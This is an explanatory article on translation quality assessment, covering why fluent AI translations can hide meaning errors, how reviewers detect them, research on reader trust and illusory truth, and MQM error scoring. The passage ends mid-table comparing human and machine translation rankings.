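# Catching Meaning Errors in Fluent AI Output: Methods and Evidence from Translation Quality Assessment

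## Adequacy and fluency: how a well-written translation can be wrong

Translation quality assessment is the practice of judging translations and finding their errors. Translators do it, as do the agencies that employ them and the researchers who build machine-translation systems. All of them have long dealt with a problem that now faces anyone who checks the work of an AI system: a passage can read well and still misstate what it should convey. Take an instruction from a German medicine leaflet:

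*Nehmen Sie höchstens zwei Tabletten täglich, nicht auf nüchternen Magen.*

The patient should take no more than two tablets a day, and should not take them on an empty stomach. Here are three English versions:

- "Take you at the most two tablets daily, not on empty stomach."
- "Take at least two tablets a day, but not on an empty stomach."
- "Take no more than two tablets a day."

No native speaker would write "Take you at the most", but a patient who follows that version will take the medicine correctly. The "at least" version turns a maximum into a minimum. The shortest version gets the dose right but omits the warning about the empty stomach. The clumsy version is the only one of the three that is safe to follow, but an English reader who knows no German would probably distrust it.

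The German sentence is the *source*, the text or intention that an output should convey. Each English version is an *output*, the text being checked, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. *Adequacy*, which professional standards often call accuracy, is how fully and correctly the output conveys the meaning of the source. *Fluency* is how well the output reads in its own language, regardless of the source. A *meaning error* is a failure of adequacy in which something is mistranslated, omitted, added or reversed.

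Fluency also differs from comprehensibility. Popović (2020), in *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, gives "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as a fluent sentence that nobody can understand, and "All these experiment was carry out this year" as an ungrammatical one that everybody can understand. Adequacy covers what the source leaves open as well as what it states. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, use the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," in which the proposal could belong to either man. If the target language allows the same ambiguity, a translator who makes the proposal Mohan's has added information that is not in the source.

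### How evaluators came to score the two separately

The practice of scoring intelligibility and fidelity separately goes back at least to ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), an appendix to the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which advised the US government on machine translation. John B. Carroll, who ran the experiment, used six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Raters first scored sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, without seeing the original. They scored fidelity indirectly, by reading the translation, then the original, and rating how much the original added to what they had understood. A 9 meant that the original completely changed or reversed the meaning, so a high score marked a bad translation. Eighteen raters could read scientific Russian. The other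 eighteen, Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian, compared the output with a careful English translation instead of the original.

ALPAC called intelligibility and fidelity "conceptually" independent, but in the results they were hardly independent at all. The human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30 for intelligibility and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72, and the fidelity scores separated the six translations in the same way. The raters who knew Russian added nothing to the ranking. The two scores carried different information only on a few particular sentences. Those sentences have little bearing on a ranking of whole translations by their averages, but they are the ones that matter to someone who has to catch errors.

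The terms adequacy and fluency came into common use in the evaluations that the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ran in the early 1990s. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, report that the organizers first used panels of professional translators, but replaced them with ordinary English speakers because they could rarely get enough experts for a week and the experts struggled to agree. To score adequacy, the English speakers read a professional translation fragment by fragment and judged how much of each fragment's information they could find in the machine output. To score fluency, they judged each output sentence as English, without comparing it to another text. Neither task required knowing the source language, but adequacy scoring relied on the professional translation to represent the source accurately.

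By 2007, judges usually rated translations on two five-point scales. Adequacy measured how much of the meaning was preserved, from "all" to "none", and fluency ranged from "flawless English" to "incomprehensible". In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) found that judges' scores on the two scales correlated so strongly that the distinction "might be false".

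Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, offer a good answer to that doubt. Simpson's paradox occurs when a relationship that holds across a whole collection vanishes or reverses within its parts. Most translations of easy source sentences are both accurate and fluent, while translations of hard ones tend to be poor on both counts, so the two qualities rise and fall together across the whole collection. Among translations of the same sentence, however, the more fluent ones tend to be less accurate. For "I issued you a refund of the book", a German version that used the plain verb for "gave" scored 25 out of 25 for fluency and 23 for accuracy. A version with the exact verb in a stiff, formal tense scored 23 for fluency and 25 for accuracy.

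In human ratings of machine translations, Lim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between adequacy and fluency across the whole collection, but mostly negative correlations among translations of the same sentence. In a second collection, of translations by learners, the correlations within sentences were also mostly negative, but the pooled correlation was close to zero, so only the machine translations showed the full reversal from positive to negative. Fluency is some evidence of the general quality of a translator or system, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is translated correctly.

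Annotators in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) still separate accuracy errors from fluency and style errors, using a reduced form of MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a widely used typology and scoring system for translation errors). Most of the popular automatic metrics examined in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) lean toward adequacy, or how well a translation preserves meaning.

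### Why the broken sentences disappeared

The two scores also matched closely in the older studies partly because of how the older systems worked. Statistical machine translation, the dominant approach before neural networks, used large tables of phrases and their translations, extracted from existing translated texts. The system cut a sentence into phrases, looked each one up and joined the results in the most likely order. It had to account for every part of the source, and where the table had no entry it copied the foreign word across. Errors therefore tended to be visible in the translation itself. One output in the 2007 evaluation began "Can the US their occupation sustained", with the German word order still in place, so even a reader who knew no German could see that something had gone wrong.

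A neural system, which has no phrase table, converts the source into a numerical representation and then writes the output piece by piece, choosing each word based on that representation and the words it has already written. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) describes such a system as a language model of the target language conditioned on the source. Using the earlier words keeps the sentence grammatical, but nothing explicit forces the system to cover the whole source. When the source is unlike the training text, the system can more or less ignore it and still write fluent sentences. Large language models also write one piece at a time, with the source as part of the text they continue.

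*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compares statistical and neural systems. The German verb *einkesselte*, which in context means that police closed in on a man, was missing from both systems' training data. The statistical system produced "police einkesselte him", while the neural system produced "police stabbed him". Given *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), a statistical system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", and a neural system trained on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". Koehn and Knowles also estimated that, in a test on 64,379 source words, the neural system dropped 3,769 (5.9 percent) and the statistical system 2,274 (3.5 percent), although the two had the same overall quality score.

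Müller and colleagues measured the change by training neural and statistical systems on German medical texts and testing them on other material, including software manuals, laws and film subtitles. The lead author rated samples of 100 sentences per subject area without knowing which system had produced them. On the unfamiliar material, 35 percent of the neural translations were inadequate yet at least partly fluent, compared with 4 percent of the statistical ones. On medical text, the figures were 2 percent and 1 percent. Because the study used one rater and a deliberately harsh test, 35 percent is a poor estimate of everyday error, but the gap between the systems is too wide to attribute to the rater.

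In more ordinary conditions such errors were rare. Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, ran an automatic detector over the output of 36 systems translating talks from six languages into English. Fluent but inadequate segments (usually single sentences) were more common in the neural systems' output than in the statistical systems', but they made up less than 2 percent of segments for every system. All these systems are now obsolete, so their error rates are not a reliable guide to current models. But Gain and colleagues, writing in 2026, still describe fluent output from language models that conceals errors until someone compares it with the source.

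### Who is checking, and what they can read

A reviewer's options depend on which of the two texts the reviewer can read.

Someone who reads both languages can carry out *bilingual revision*, which means comparing the output with its source throughout. Only this comparison lets a person see directly that "at least" should have been "at most", or that a warning was left out.

In *monolingual review*, the reviewer reads only the output. They can judge fluency and may notice a contradiction or an implausible claim, but they can miss a translation that confuses a minimum dose of two tablets a day with a maximum, because both are plausible. To check adequacy, they need either a second translation from a trusted source, as in the ARPA evaluations, or *quality estimation*, in which software predicts the quality of a translation without a human reference translation.

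When a hospital has an English consent form translated for patients who read Vietnamese, its staff know what the form should say but often cannot read the translation. They can use *back-translation*, in which a second translator turns the Vietnamese back into English and the staff compare the two English texts.

Readers who know only some of the source language can still miss meaning errors. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, showed 452 visitors to a Washington museum short Spanish messages with English translations, some of them faulty. Visitors with high proficiency in Spanish noticed errors of every kind. Those with some Spanish, who made up 78 percent of the sample, noticed poor English but missed the meaning errors. Those with no Spanish did not reliably notice either kind of error. The study is weak evidence of how well highly proficient readers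 catch errors, because only 36 visitors claimed high proficiency and all visitors rated their own. It provides better evidence that knowing some of the language is not enough to do a bilingual reviewer's job.

People who use other kinds of AI output are in the same positions. A doctor who has both the recording of a consultation and an AI-written note can compare them. A manager who receives only an AI summary of a long report has nothing to compare it with. A person who asks for a program in plain English knows what it should do but may be unable to read the code.

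### Measuring a check, and why rare errors cause trouble

Two numbers describe how well any of these checks works:

*Detection rate* = real errors that the check flags ÷ all real errors

*False alarm rate* = correct passages that the check flags ÷ all correct passages

A check needs to catch errors without flagging correct sentences. A reviewer who flags every sentence has a detection rate of 100 percent but doesn't help anyone tell which sentences are wrong. Overall accuracy can't replace measuring both, because if 1 percent of sentences contain an error, a reviewer who flags nothing is right 99 percent of the time.

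One percent is a realistic rate for fluent but misleading translations. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, counted 434 among the 43,911 segments that systems had submitted to a 2016 translation competition, or 0.99 percent. Suppose, then, that 100 sentences in 10,000 contain a meaning error, and that a check catches 90 percent of those sentences and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

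| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a meaning error | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct sentences | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flags, 90 are real. About 85 percent of the alarms are false, even though the check is a good one by most standards. The cause is the size of the two groups: 5 percent of 9,900 is a much larger number than 90 percent of 100. In general, if *p* is the share of sentences with an error, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

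share of flags that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If the share of faulty sentences rose from 1 percent to 20 percent, 82 percent of the same check's flags would be real errors. At 1 percent, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent for half the flags to be real.

The check is still useful because it cuts the number of sentences that need a second look from 10,000 to 585, and those 585 contain nine-tenths of the errors. But reviewers will find nothing wrong with about five out of six flagged sentences, so they may start approving them without checking carefully. Even if only 1 percent of sentences contain errors, a 100-sentence text has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one, assuming errors occur independently.

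The formula also explains why a detector can look better in published tests than it is in practice. Its precision, the share of its flags that are real errors, depends on how common errors are in the test set. Martindale and colleagues built a detector whose adequacy component had a precision of 99.6 percent on a test set to which they had added randomly mismatched sentences. When they ran the full detector on real translations, it flagged under 2 percent of them, and they expected even that figure to be too high.

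## What readers notice when they see only the output

Suppose a translated hospital letter tells a patient to come for an operation at 7:30 on Tuesday 14 May, and not to eat after midnight. If the translator had written "Tuesday 15 May", the patient could check a calendar and see that the 15th is a Wednesday. A letter that told the patient to fast for three weeks would look wrong to anyone, and so would one that said "not to eat behind midnight". But if the original gave the time as 6:30, the letter still makes sense, and the patient arrives an hour late. If the original also said to stop taking blood thinners and the translator skipped that sentence, nothing in the letter suggests that anything is missing.

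In monolingual review, readers can notice an error only if it clashes with the rest of the text, what they already know or normal usage. Readers can spot the wrong date because the letter gives the same information twice, but most texts state most facts only once. Trained revisers who work without the source face the same limit, as do people who rate AI answers just by reading them.

Something that looks wrong in a translation may not be the translator's mistake. Originals also contain wrong dates and clumsy sentences, and a faithful translation may keep them. Readers who see only the output therefore raise false alarms as well as miss errors.

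### How many errors stay hidden

Popović measured both by having the same people check the same translations twice. Google Translate, Bing and Amazon Translate had translated 222 English film and product reviews, about 1,500 sentences, into Croatian and Serbian in January 2020. The annotators were researchers and students of computational linguistics who were native speakers of the target language and fluent in English. They first read only the translation, marking anything they could not understand as a major problem and anything understandable but badly put as a minor one. About two weeks later, they compared the translation with the English and marked the words whose meaning had changed.

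The columns below show what the annotators had marked in the first reading, without the source.

| | Major problem | Minor problem | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a major meaning error | 885 (45%) | 490 (25%) | 588 (30%) | 1,963 |
| All other words | 1,002 (6%) | 2,183 (12%) | about 14,700 (82%) | about 17,900 |

Reading without the source, the annotators saw nothing wrong with 30 percent of the words that turned out to have a major meaning error, and only a minor problem with another 25 percent. If only major marks count as flags, their detection rate was 45 percent and their false alarm rate about 6 percent. Counting minor marks too raises the detection rate to 70 percent and the false alarm rate to 18 percent.

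The annotators found 660 correctly translated words incomprehensible. An error in the surrounding words caused a third of these false alarms, and a reviewer who checked the whole sentence against the source would have found the error.

Omissions, which the annotators also marked, were much harder to notice. Of all the gaps they marked in either reading, they marked 71.5 percent only when they saw the English and 9.3 percent in both readings. The other 19.2 percent were places where they had suspected a gap but nothing was missing. Of the real omissions, the annotators missed about 88 percent until they had the source. Two out of three of the gaps they suspected from the translation alone did not exist.

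Popović found that readers can notice a type of error in one sentence and miss it in another. Annotators accepted a review in which "the mummy's ghost" became "the mother's ghost", and another in which "extremely uncomfortable" became "extremely awkward". They did notice the error when "Best readily available food coloring" became something like "Best easy coloring of food". All three translations use a word in the wrong sense, which is harder to see when that sense happens to fit the sentence. Errors of this type made up 24 percent of the mistranslated words that the annotators accepted and 27 percent of those they found incomprehensible.

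These figures probably overstate how much ordinary readers would notice. The annotators were looking for problems, and because they knew English, they could sometimes guess what a strange phrase had been in the original. About one word in ten had a major meaning error, but that rate is out of date. It comes from informal text translated by systems that are now almost seven years old.

### Which errors cost a system its readers' trust

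Readers also seem to base their trust in a translation system on the errors they can see. Martindale and Carpuat showed 89 adults in the United States five machine translations of news passages. After each one, participants said how much they trusted the system. They then saw a human translation of the same passage and could change their answer. Only the fourth machine translation differed between groups: 29 people saw a good version, 32 a clumsy one, and 28 a misleading one that read fairly well but gave the wrong meaning.

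Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation and recovered as soon as participants saw the next good one. After the misleading translation it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that had seen a good version. Even seeing the correct human translation made no clear difference to participants' trust in the misleading passage, which averaged 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards.

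Martindale and Carpuat's pilot study was small and used one example of each kind of error. The clumsy passage was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise successful participants failed its comprehension question, so participants may have lost trust because they could not understand it rather than because of its style. Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether people noticed that the human translation contradicted the misleading one. The machine translations came from systems entered in a 2016 competition, so the study offers little evidence about current systems. It is more useful as evidence that readers can overlook a meaning error even with a correct version in front of them.

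### What people do with a faulty translation

In their museum study, Xiao and colleagues had visitors act on translations as well as rate them. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. Each of four messages described a place she had been. Visitors saw each message in Spanish with an English translation, which they rated as correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two photographs showed the place, said how confident they were, and learned whether they were right.

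The first and last translations were correct. The middle two contained errors, and the researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three kinds:

- Poor English that still pointed to the right photograph, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a message about a stringed instrument in a glass case.
- A wrong meaning that did not affect the choice, such as "Take it to the third floor" where the Spanish said "I went up to the third floor".
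- A wrong meaning that pointed to the wrong photograph. "Write letters and signs of many languages" stood for a message in which the woman had stepped on the letters. The right photograph showed a floor covered in writing, and the wrong one a wall of handwritten notes.

The harm depended on the decision as much as on the translation. The researchers also made "Write letters and signs" a harmless error by replacing the wall of notes with a photograph of a girl looking at a newspaper on a screen.

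Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong photograph more often when the translation was misleading. Those with high proficiency did equally well with every kind of error. Visitors with weaker Spanish were less confident overall, but the researchers found no sign that anyone's confidence dropped when a translation contained an error.

At the end, visitors reported how they had judged the translations. Those with good Spanish mostly relied on their knowledge of the language. Others were more likely to compare the Spanish and English texts for mismatches. Visitors who had seen misleading translations reported doing this more than those who had seen harmless errors. Comparing the texts was a sensible response to getting an answer wrong, but it did not keep visitors without enough Spanish from choosing the wrong photograph.

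Experiencing the consequences of an error also made people slightly less willing to use the system again. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 3.00 after harmless meaning errors, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after poor English. The difference between the first two is significant but only a tenth of a point. Unlike most users, these visitors learned from the experiment at once when they were wrong, whereas someone who misreads a hospital letter may find out much later or never.

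Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the source language rely too much on translations because they have no other way to judge them, not because they feel sure. The confidence ratings fit that explanation. But the task also forced some of this reliance, since visitors had to pick a photograph and could not ask a Spanish speaker or try another translator. The finding that people with no Spanish missed even poor English is weaker still, because it comes from 63 people in three groups. One of the supposed meaning errors, "I listened to the babbles of a little baby", is hardly an error, since it leaves out only that the baby was a girl.

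### Does easy reading make a text seem true?

Psychologists theorize that people treat the ease of taking in information as a sign that it is true, which could explain why readers miss errors in well-written text. They call this ease *processing fluency*. It is a feature of the reader's experience, whereas fluency in translation assessment is a feature of the text, but well-written text is usually easier to take in.

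Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They had 229 undergraduates judge 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some statements were in colours that stood out well, such as blue and red, and others were in weaker colours, such as yellow and light blue. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones more often. Only the colour of the words varied, so ease of reading seemed to be the cause. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

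Hassan and Barber (2021) explain in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out, for example, that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But people notice the feeling of ease more than its cause. Relying on ease would have worked fairly well for readers of older translation systems, since many wrong translations were also badly written.

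Later attempts to repeat the basic finding have had mixed results. Aktepe and Heck (2025) report two online experiments in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*. People read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. When the researchers pooled these results with earlier studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than previously thought. Research on accents is similarly divided. In a well-known experiment, listeners found trivia less believable in a foreign accent. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) cites one later study that confirmed this and several that did not. It also reports a new experiment in which 60 Italians heard statements from either native speakers or speakers with strong foreign accents. Repeating a statement made it more believable by a similar amount for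 both kinds of speaker, although the theory predicted a smaller gain for accented speech.

The evidence on repetition itself is much stronger. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for a shortage of small studies with weak results, they found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if repetition made no difference.

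That figure may not apply to polished AI output, because people usually read a translation or a summary only once. Repetition may also work by something other than making a statement easier to read. Ye and colleagues explain that it may strengthen the links between ideas in memory, so that the statement fits better with what a person already seems to know. Good prose would not strengthen those links on a first reading.

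Studies of wording are closer to the case of a fluent translation. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which people read financial reports with either simple or difficult wording. Readers were more inclined to trust the simply worded report, and they also reacted more strongly to it, whether the news was good or bad.

Good writing may therefore make an error somewhat more believable, but there is little evidence of a large effect on a single reading. Popović's results can also be explained without such an effect, because a reader who sees "the mother's ghost" has no reason to object to it, however easy or hard the sentence is to read.

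### Knowledge of the subject and instructions to check

Subject knowledge gives readers only partial protection against repeated false statements. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew better, because they did not always use what they knew. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes part of that account. Its experiments fit a model in which people consult their knowledge first and, when that is not enough, rely on how easy the statement is to process. Among 198 participants, repetition made even obviously false statements seem truer, though the effect was smaller (0.17 standard deviations) than for plausible false ones (0.25). In a second experiment, showing people a helpful fact just before each statement made them much more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition.

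People who check claims for a living can still find a claim more believable because they have seen it before. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested 199 professional content moderators in India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated how interesting 16 COVID-19 headlines were, and later judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5 percent of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3 percent of the new ones.

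Changing the task did help. When Lin and colleagues asked some of the 239 moderators in a second experiment to rate accuracy instead of interest at the first reading, repetition no longer made false headlines more believable to them. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, had found the same in two experiments with 575 people. One explanation, which *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* discusses, is that people who judge a statement as they read it store a "true" or "false" tag with it.

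Across the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect of repetition on how true people rated statements was 0.47 when they just read the statements the first time. It was 0.10, not significantly different from zero, when they judged truth at that first reading. A general warning that some statements might be false made no significant difference. Marking particular statements as false did, and on average people then rated those statements slightly less true than new ones. In a translation, though, only someone who had already checked it against the source could mark the false statements.

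Instructing readers to judge accuracy has a similar limit. It makes them use what they know, but they still don't know what the source says. A reader who knows the subject may even judge whether the output is true rather than whether it matches the source. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but it may be an accurate translation, and if it is, a reviewer who changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" introduces a meaning error.

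## Error typologies: classifying, weighting and scoring meaning errors

MQM consists of an error typology, which is a list of defined error types, and a scoring model, which turns the errors an evaluator finds into a number (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024, *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*). A translator loses no points for repeating a false claim from the source, although the evaluator can log it as a source error.

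Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014) proposed *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, a system for classifying translation errors, when translation companies judged quality in many different ways and the methods for human and machine translation were too different to compare. Its standard list of error types now has seven groups: accuracy, terminology, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions (such as date formats), audience appropriateness, and design. Each organization picks the types it needs and can add finer ones, such as "false friend" for a foreign word that looks like an English word but means something else.

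### How an evaluator marks a translation

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) gave professional translators a typical set of instructions in *Experts, Errors, and Context*:

1. Read each segment of the source and its translation, in the context of the whole document.
2. Highlight the words that are wrong. An omission leaves nothing to highlight in the translation, so highlight the missing words in the source.
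3. Choose an error type.
4. Choose a severity.

Two mistranslated words in one sentence count as two errors. If one stretch of text has several errors, the evaluator records only the most severe, and accuracy errors take priority when the errors are equally severe. Evaluators marked at most five errors per segment. If a segment was too garbled for them to separate the errors, they marked all of it as a "non-translation".

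The accuracy types below include those in a current MQM-based list from the translation company Lilt. Lilt's list also has a type for bad matches from a database of earlier translations. Most of the examples use the German medicine leaflet.

| Accuracy type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | The translation misstates the source | "at least" for *höchstens* ("at most") |
| Omission | Content is missing | No warning about an empty stomach |
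| Addition | The translation has content that the source lacks | "two tablets a day, after breakfast" |
| Untranslated | Source text remains | "not on *nüchternen Magen*" |
| Over-translation | The wording is too specific | "painkiller" for *Arzneimittel* ("medicine") |
| Under-translation | The wording is too general | "medicine" for *Tabletten* ("tablets") |
| Do not translate | The translator changed text that should have stayed as it was | An English version of a brand name |

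Omissions can be awkward to classify. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* criticizes MQM for lacking detailed guidance on ambiguous error types, and gives omission as an example.

Fluency error types include spelling, grammar, punctuation, inconsistency, garbled characters and the wrong level of formality. The current version of MQM puts most of these under linguistic conventions. Fluency and accuracy errors sometimes overlap. Leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" is a punctuation error, but it changes the meaning.

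The main types of accuracy error also apply to texts that are not translations. Huidrom and Belz (2023) reviewed lists of meaning errors in computer-generated text and found almost complete agreement on three broad types: omission, addition and substitution.

Severity is a separate choice from type. Lommel and colleagues describe four levels, with the usual penalty for each:

- **Neutral (0 points):** a change that the evaluator would merely prefer, or a problem that is not the translator's fault.
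- **Minor (1 point):** an error with a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
- **Major (5 points):** an error that seriously affects those things, for example by changing the meaning significantly.
- **Critical (25 points):** an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or could cause serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

Evaluators therefore have to know what the text is for.

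### Scoring a short passage

Here is a longer extract from the leaflet, 50 words in German:

*Nehmen Sie höchstens zwei Tabletten täglich, nicht auf nüchternen Magen. Schlucken Sie die Tabletten unzerkaut mit einem großen Glas Wasser. Trinken Sie während der Behandlung keinen Alkohol. Bewahren Sie das Arzneimittel für Kinder unzugänglich auf. Wenn Sie eine Einnahme vergessen haben, nehmen Sie beim nächsten Mal nicht die doppelte Menge.*

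One translation is fluent:

"Take at least two tablets a day, but not on an empty stomach. Swallow the tablets whole with a large glass of water. Do not drink alcohol during treatment. Keep this medicine out of the reach of children. If you miss a dose, do not take a double dose next time."

The other is clumsy:

"Take you at most two tablets daily, not on empty stomach. Swallow the tablets whole with a large glass water. Drink during the treatment no alcohol. Keep the medicine from children away. If you forget a taking, take by the next time not the double amount."

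The only error in the fluent version is "at least". The clumsy version gets every instruction right but has eight minor errors of grammar and style: "Take you", "on empty stomach", "glass water", the word order of the alcohol warning, "from children away", "a taking", "by the next time", and "take … not".

MQM's basic scoring model works like this:

*Penalty for each error type* = (minor errors × 1 + major errors × 5 + critical errors × 25) × weight of that type

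*Raw score* = 100 × (1 − total penalty ÷ number of words)

With a weight of 1 for every type, the result depends on how severe the evaluator considers "at least" to be.

| Treatment of "at least" | Fluent version | Clumsy version |
|---|---|---|
| Same as any other error (1 point) | 1 point, score 98 | 8 points, score 84 |
| Major (5 points) | 5 points, score 90 | 8 points, score 84 |
| Critical (25 points) | 25 points, score 50 | 8 points, score 84 |

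Even when the evaluator grades the dosage error as major, the dangerous translation scores better than the safe one. An organization could prevent this by doubling the weight of accuracy errors, which would raise the penalty for a major one to 10 points. Lommel and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to accuracy in legal texts and to style in marketing texts.

In a long document, a translation can pass despite a critical error, even when that error is heavily weighted. Suppose "at least two tablets" is the only error in a 5,000-word manual. The error's 25 points amount to 5 points per 1,000 words, for a raw score of 99.5. In one of Lommel and colleagues' examples, a client accepts up to 10 points per 1,000 words, so this manual would pass. Under that limit, any text of 2,500 words or more can pass with one critical error. Many organizations avoid this by failing any translation that has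 a critical error, whatever its score. The rule protects patients only if the evaluator finds the error and recognizes it as critical.

Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level because it depends so much on how people will use the text. They gave most minor errors 1 point, minor punctuation errors 0.1 and non-translations 25. To set the penalty for major errors, they tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5, which gave the best balance between a stable ranking of translation systems and the ability to tell them apart. That is a sensible way to compare systems, but it doesn't ensure that 5 points reflects the harm a major error can do. On this leaflet, the version with the wrong dose would score better under their weights.

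The American Translators Association (ATA) also gives points for errors in its certification exam. Graders have traditionally given each error 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points, and a passage fails at 18, so no single error can fail a candidate. ISO 5060, a 2024 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, offers general guidance on evaluating translations. It lets evaluators measure the length of a text in several ways, including characters, lines and words in the translation, because the same content can take many more words in one language than in another.

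### Calibrated scores and sample size

Raw scores are hard to read because they bunch up near 100. A client who accepts 5 penalty points per 1,000 words in a legal translation needs a pass mark of 99.5. If the same client accepts 28 points in technical help written by users, the pass mark there is 97.2. Calibration puts both limits at the same, more familiar score:

*Calibrated score* = 100 − penalty points per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) ÷ acceptable points per 1,000 words

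Suppose a client accepts up to 20 points per 1,000 words and wants a pass mark of 85. A translation with 15.6 points per 1,000 words has a raw score of 98.44 and a calibrated score of 100 − 15.6 × 15 ÷ 20, or 88.3. Calibration makes scores easier to compare across projects, but it does not change which translations pass unless the client also changes the limit.

Both models allow errors in proportion to length. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations whose evaluators disagreed. The evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but a seven-page sample for three or four rather than seven. Lommel and colleagues found the same pattern in surveys of quality specialists, and their non-linear model fits a logarithmic curve to the answers. On such a curve through the buyer's two examples, a 20-page sample would fail at about five major errors, compared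 with 20 under a proportional rule.

Lommel and colleagues attribute the pattern to priming, in which readers who have noticed a few errors become more alert to others and lose patience with the text. The model therefore describes how many errors evaluators tolerate. A long manual with five major errors may be no safer than one with 20, depending on what the errors are.

Small samples cause a different problem, because their error rates vary widely by chance. Suppose a translator averages 10 minor errors per 1,000 words. A 250-word page would have 2.5 on average. If errors occur independently, about 8 percent of pages would have none, and 11 percent would have five or more, at least twice the translator's usual rate. A 3,400-word sample would have 34 errors on average, and almost three out of four such samples would have between 28 and 40.

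Lommel and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends using more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words, for a score with low variability. For samples shorter than about a page, they recommend statistical quality control, a method from manufacturing that estimates the risk of accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one. Real translations are less predictable than the calculation suggests because errors cluster in difficult passages and evaluators often disagree about individual sentences. The ATA reduces the uncertainty by having candidates translate two passages of about 250 words and two graders mark the work.

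Even a large sample can miss a rare error. If a document contains one critical error and an evaluator reads a randomly chosen tenth of it, the evaluator has a 90 percent chance of missing the error. The score may still be a good estimate of the translator's average work.

### Professional evaluators and the claim of human parity

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that a machine-translation system had reached "human parity" on Chinese news translated into English. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested the claim the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They had professional translators compare human and machine translations, either as single sentences or as whole documents. The translators preferred the human versions more strongly when they saw whole documents. Someone who sees one sentence at a time cannot tell, for example, that a system has translated the same name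 in two ways.

Freitag and colleagues compared several ways of rating the same translations, using 1,418 English-to-German segments and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Each language pair had ten sets of translations, some by people and the rest by machines. Six professional translators per pair marked errors with MQM, and three of them rated each segment. Six other professionals gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6, and so did crowd workers. WMT's own ratings came from researchers and translators for translations into German, and from crowd workers for translations into English, who compared each output with a human translation instead of the Chinese source.

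The table gives the rank of each human translation and the best machine translation under each method.

| Translation | WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German: human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German: human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| German: best machine by MQM | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| English: human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
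| English: human B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| English: best machine by MQM | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

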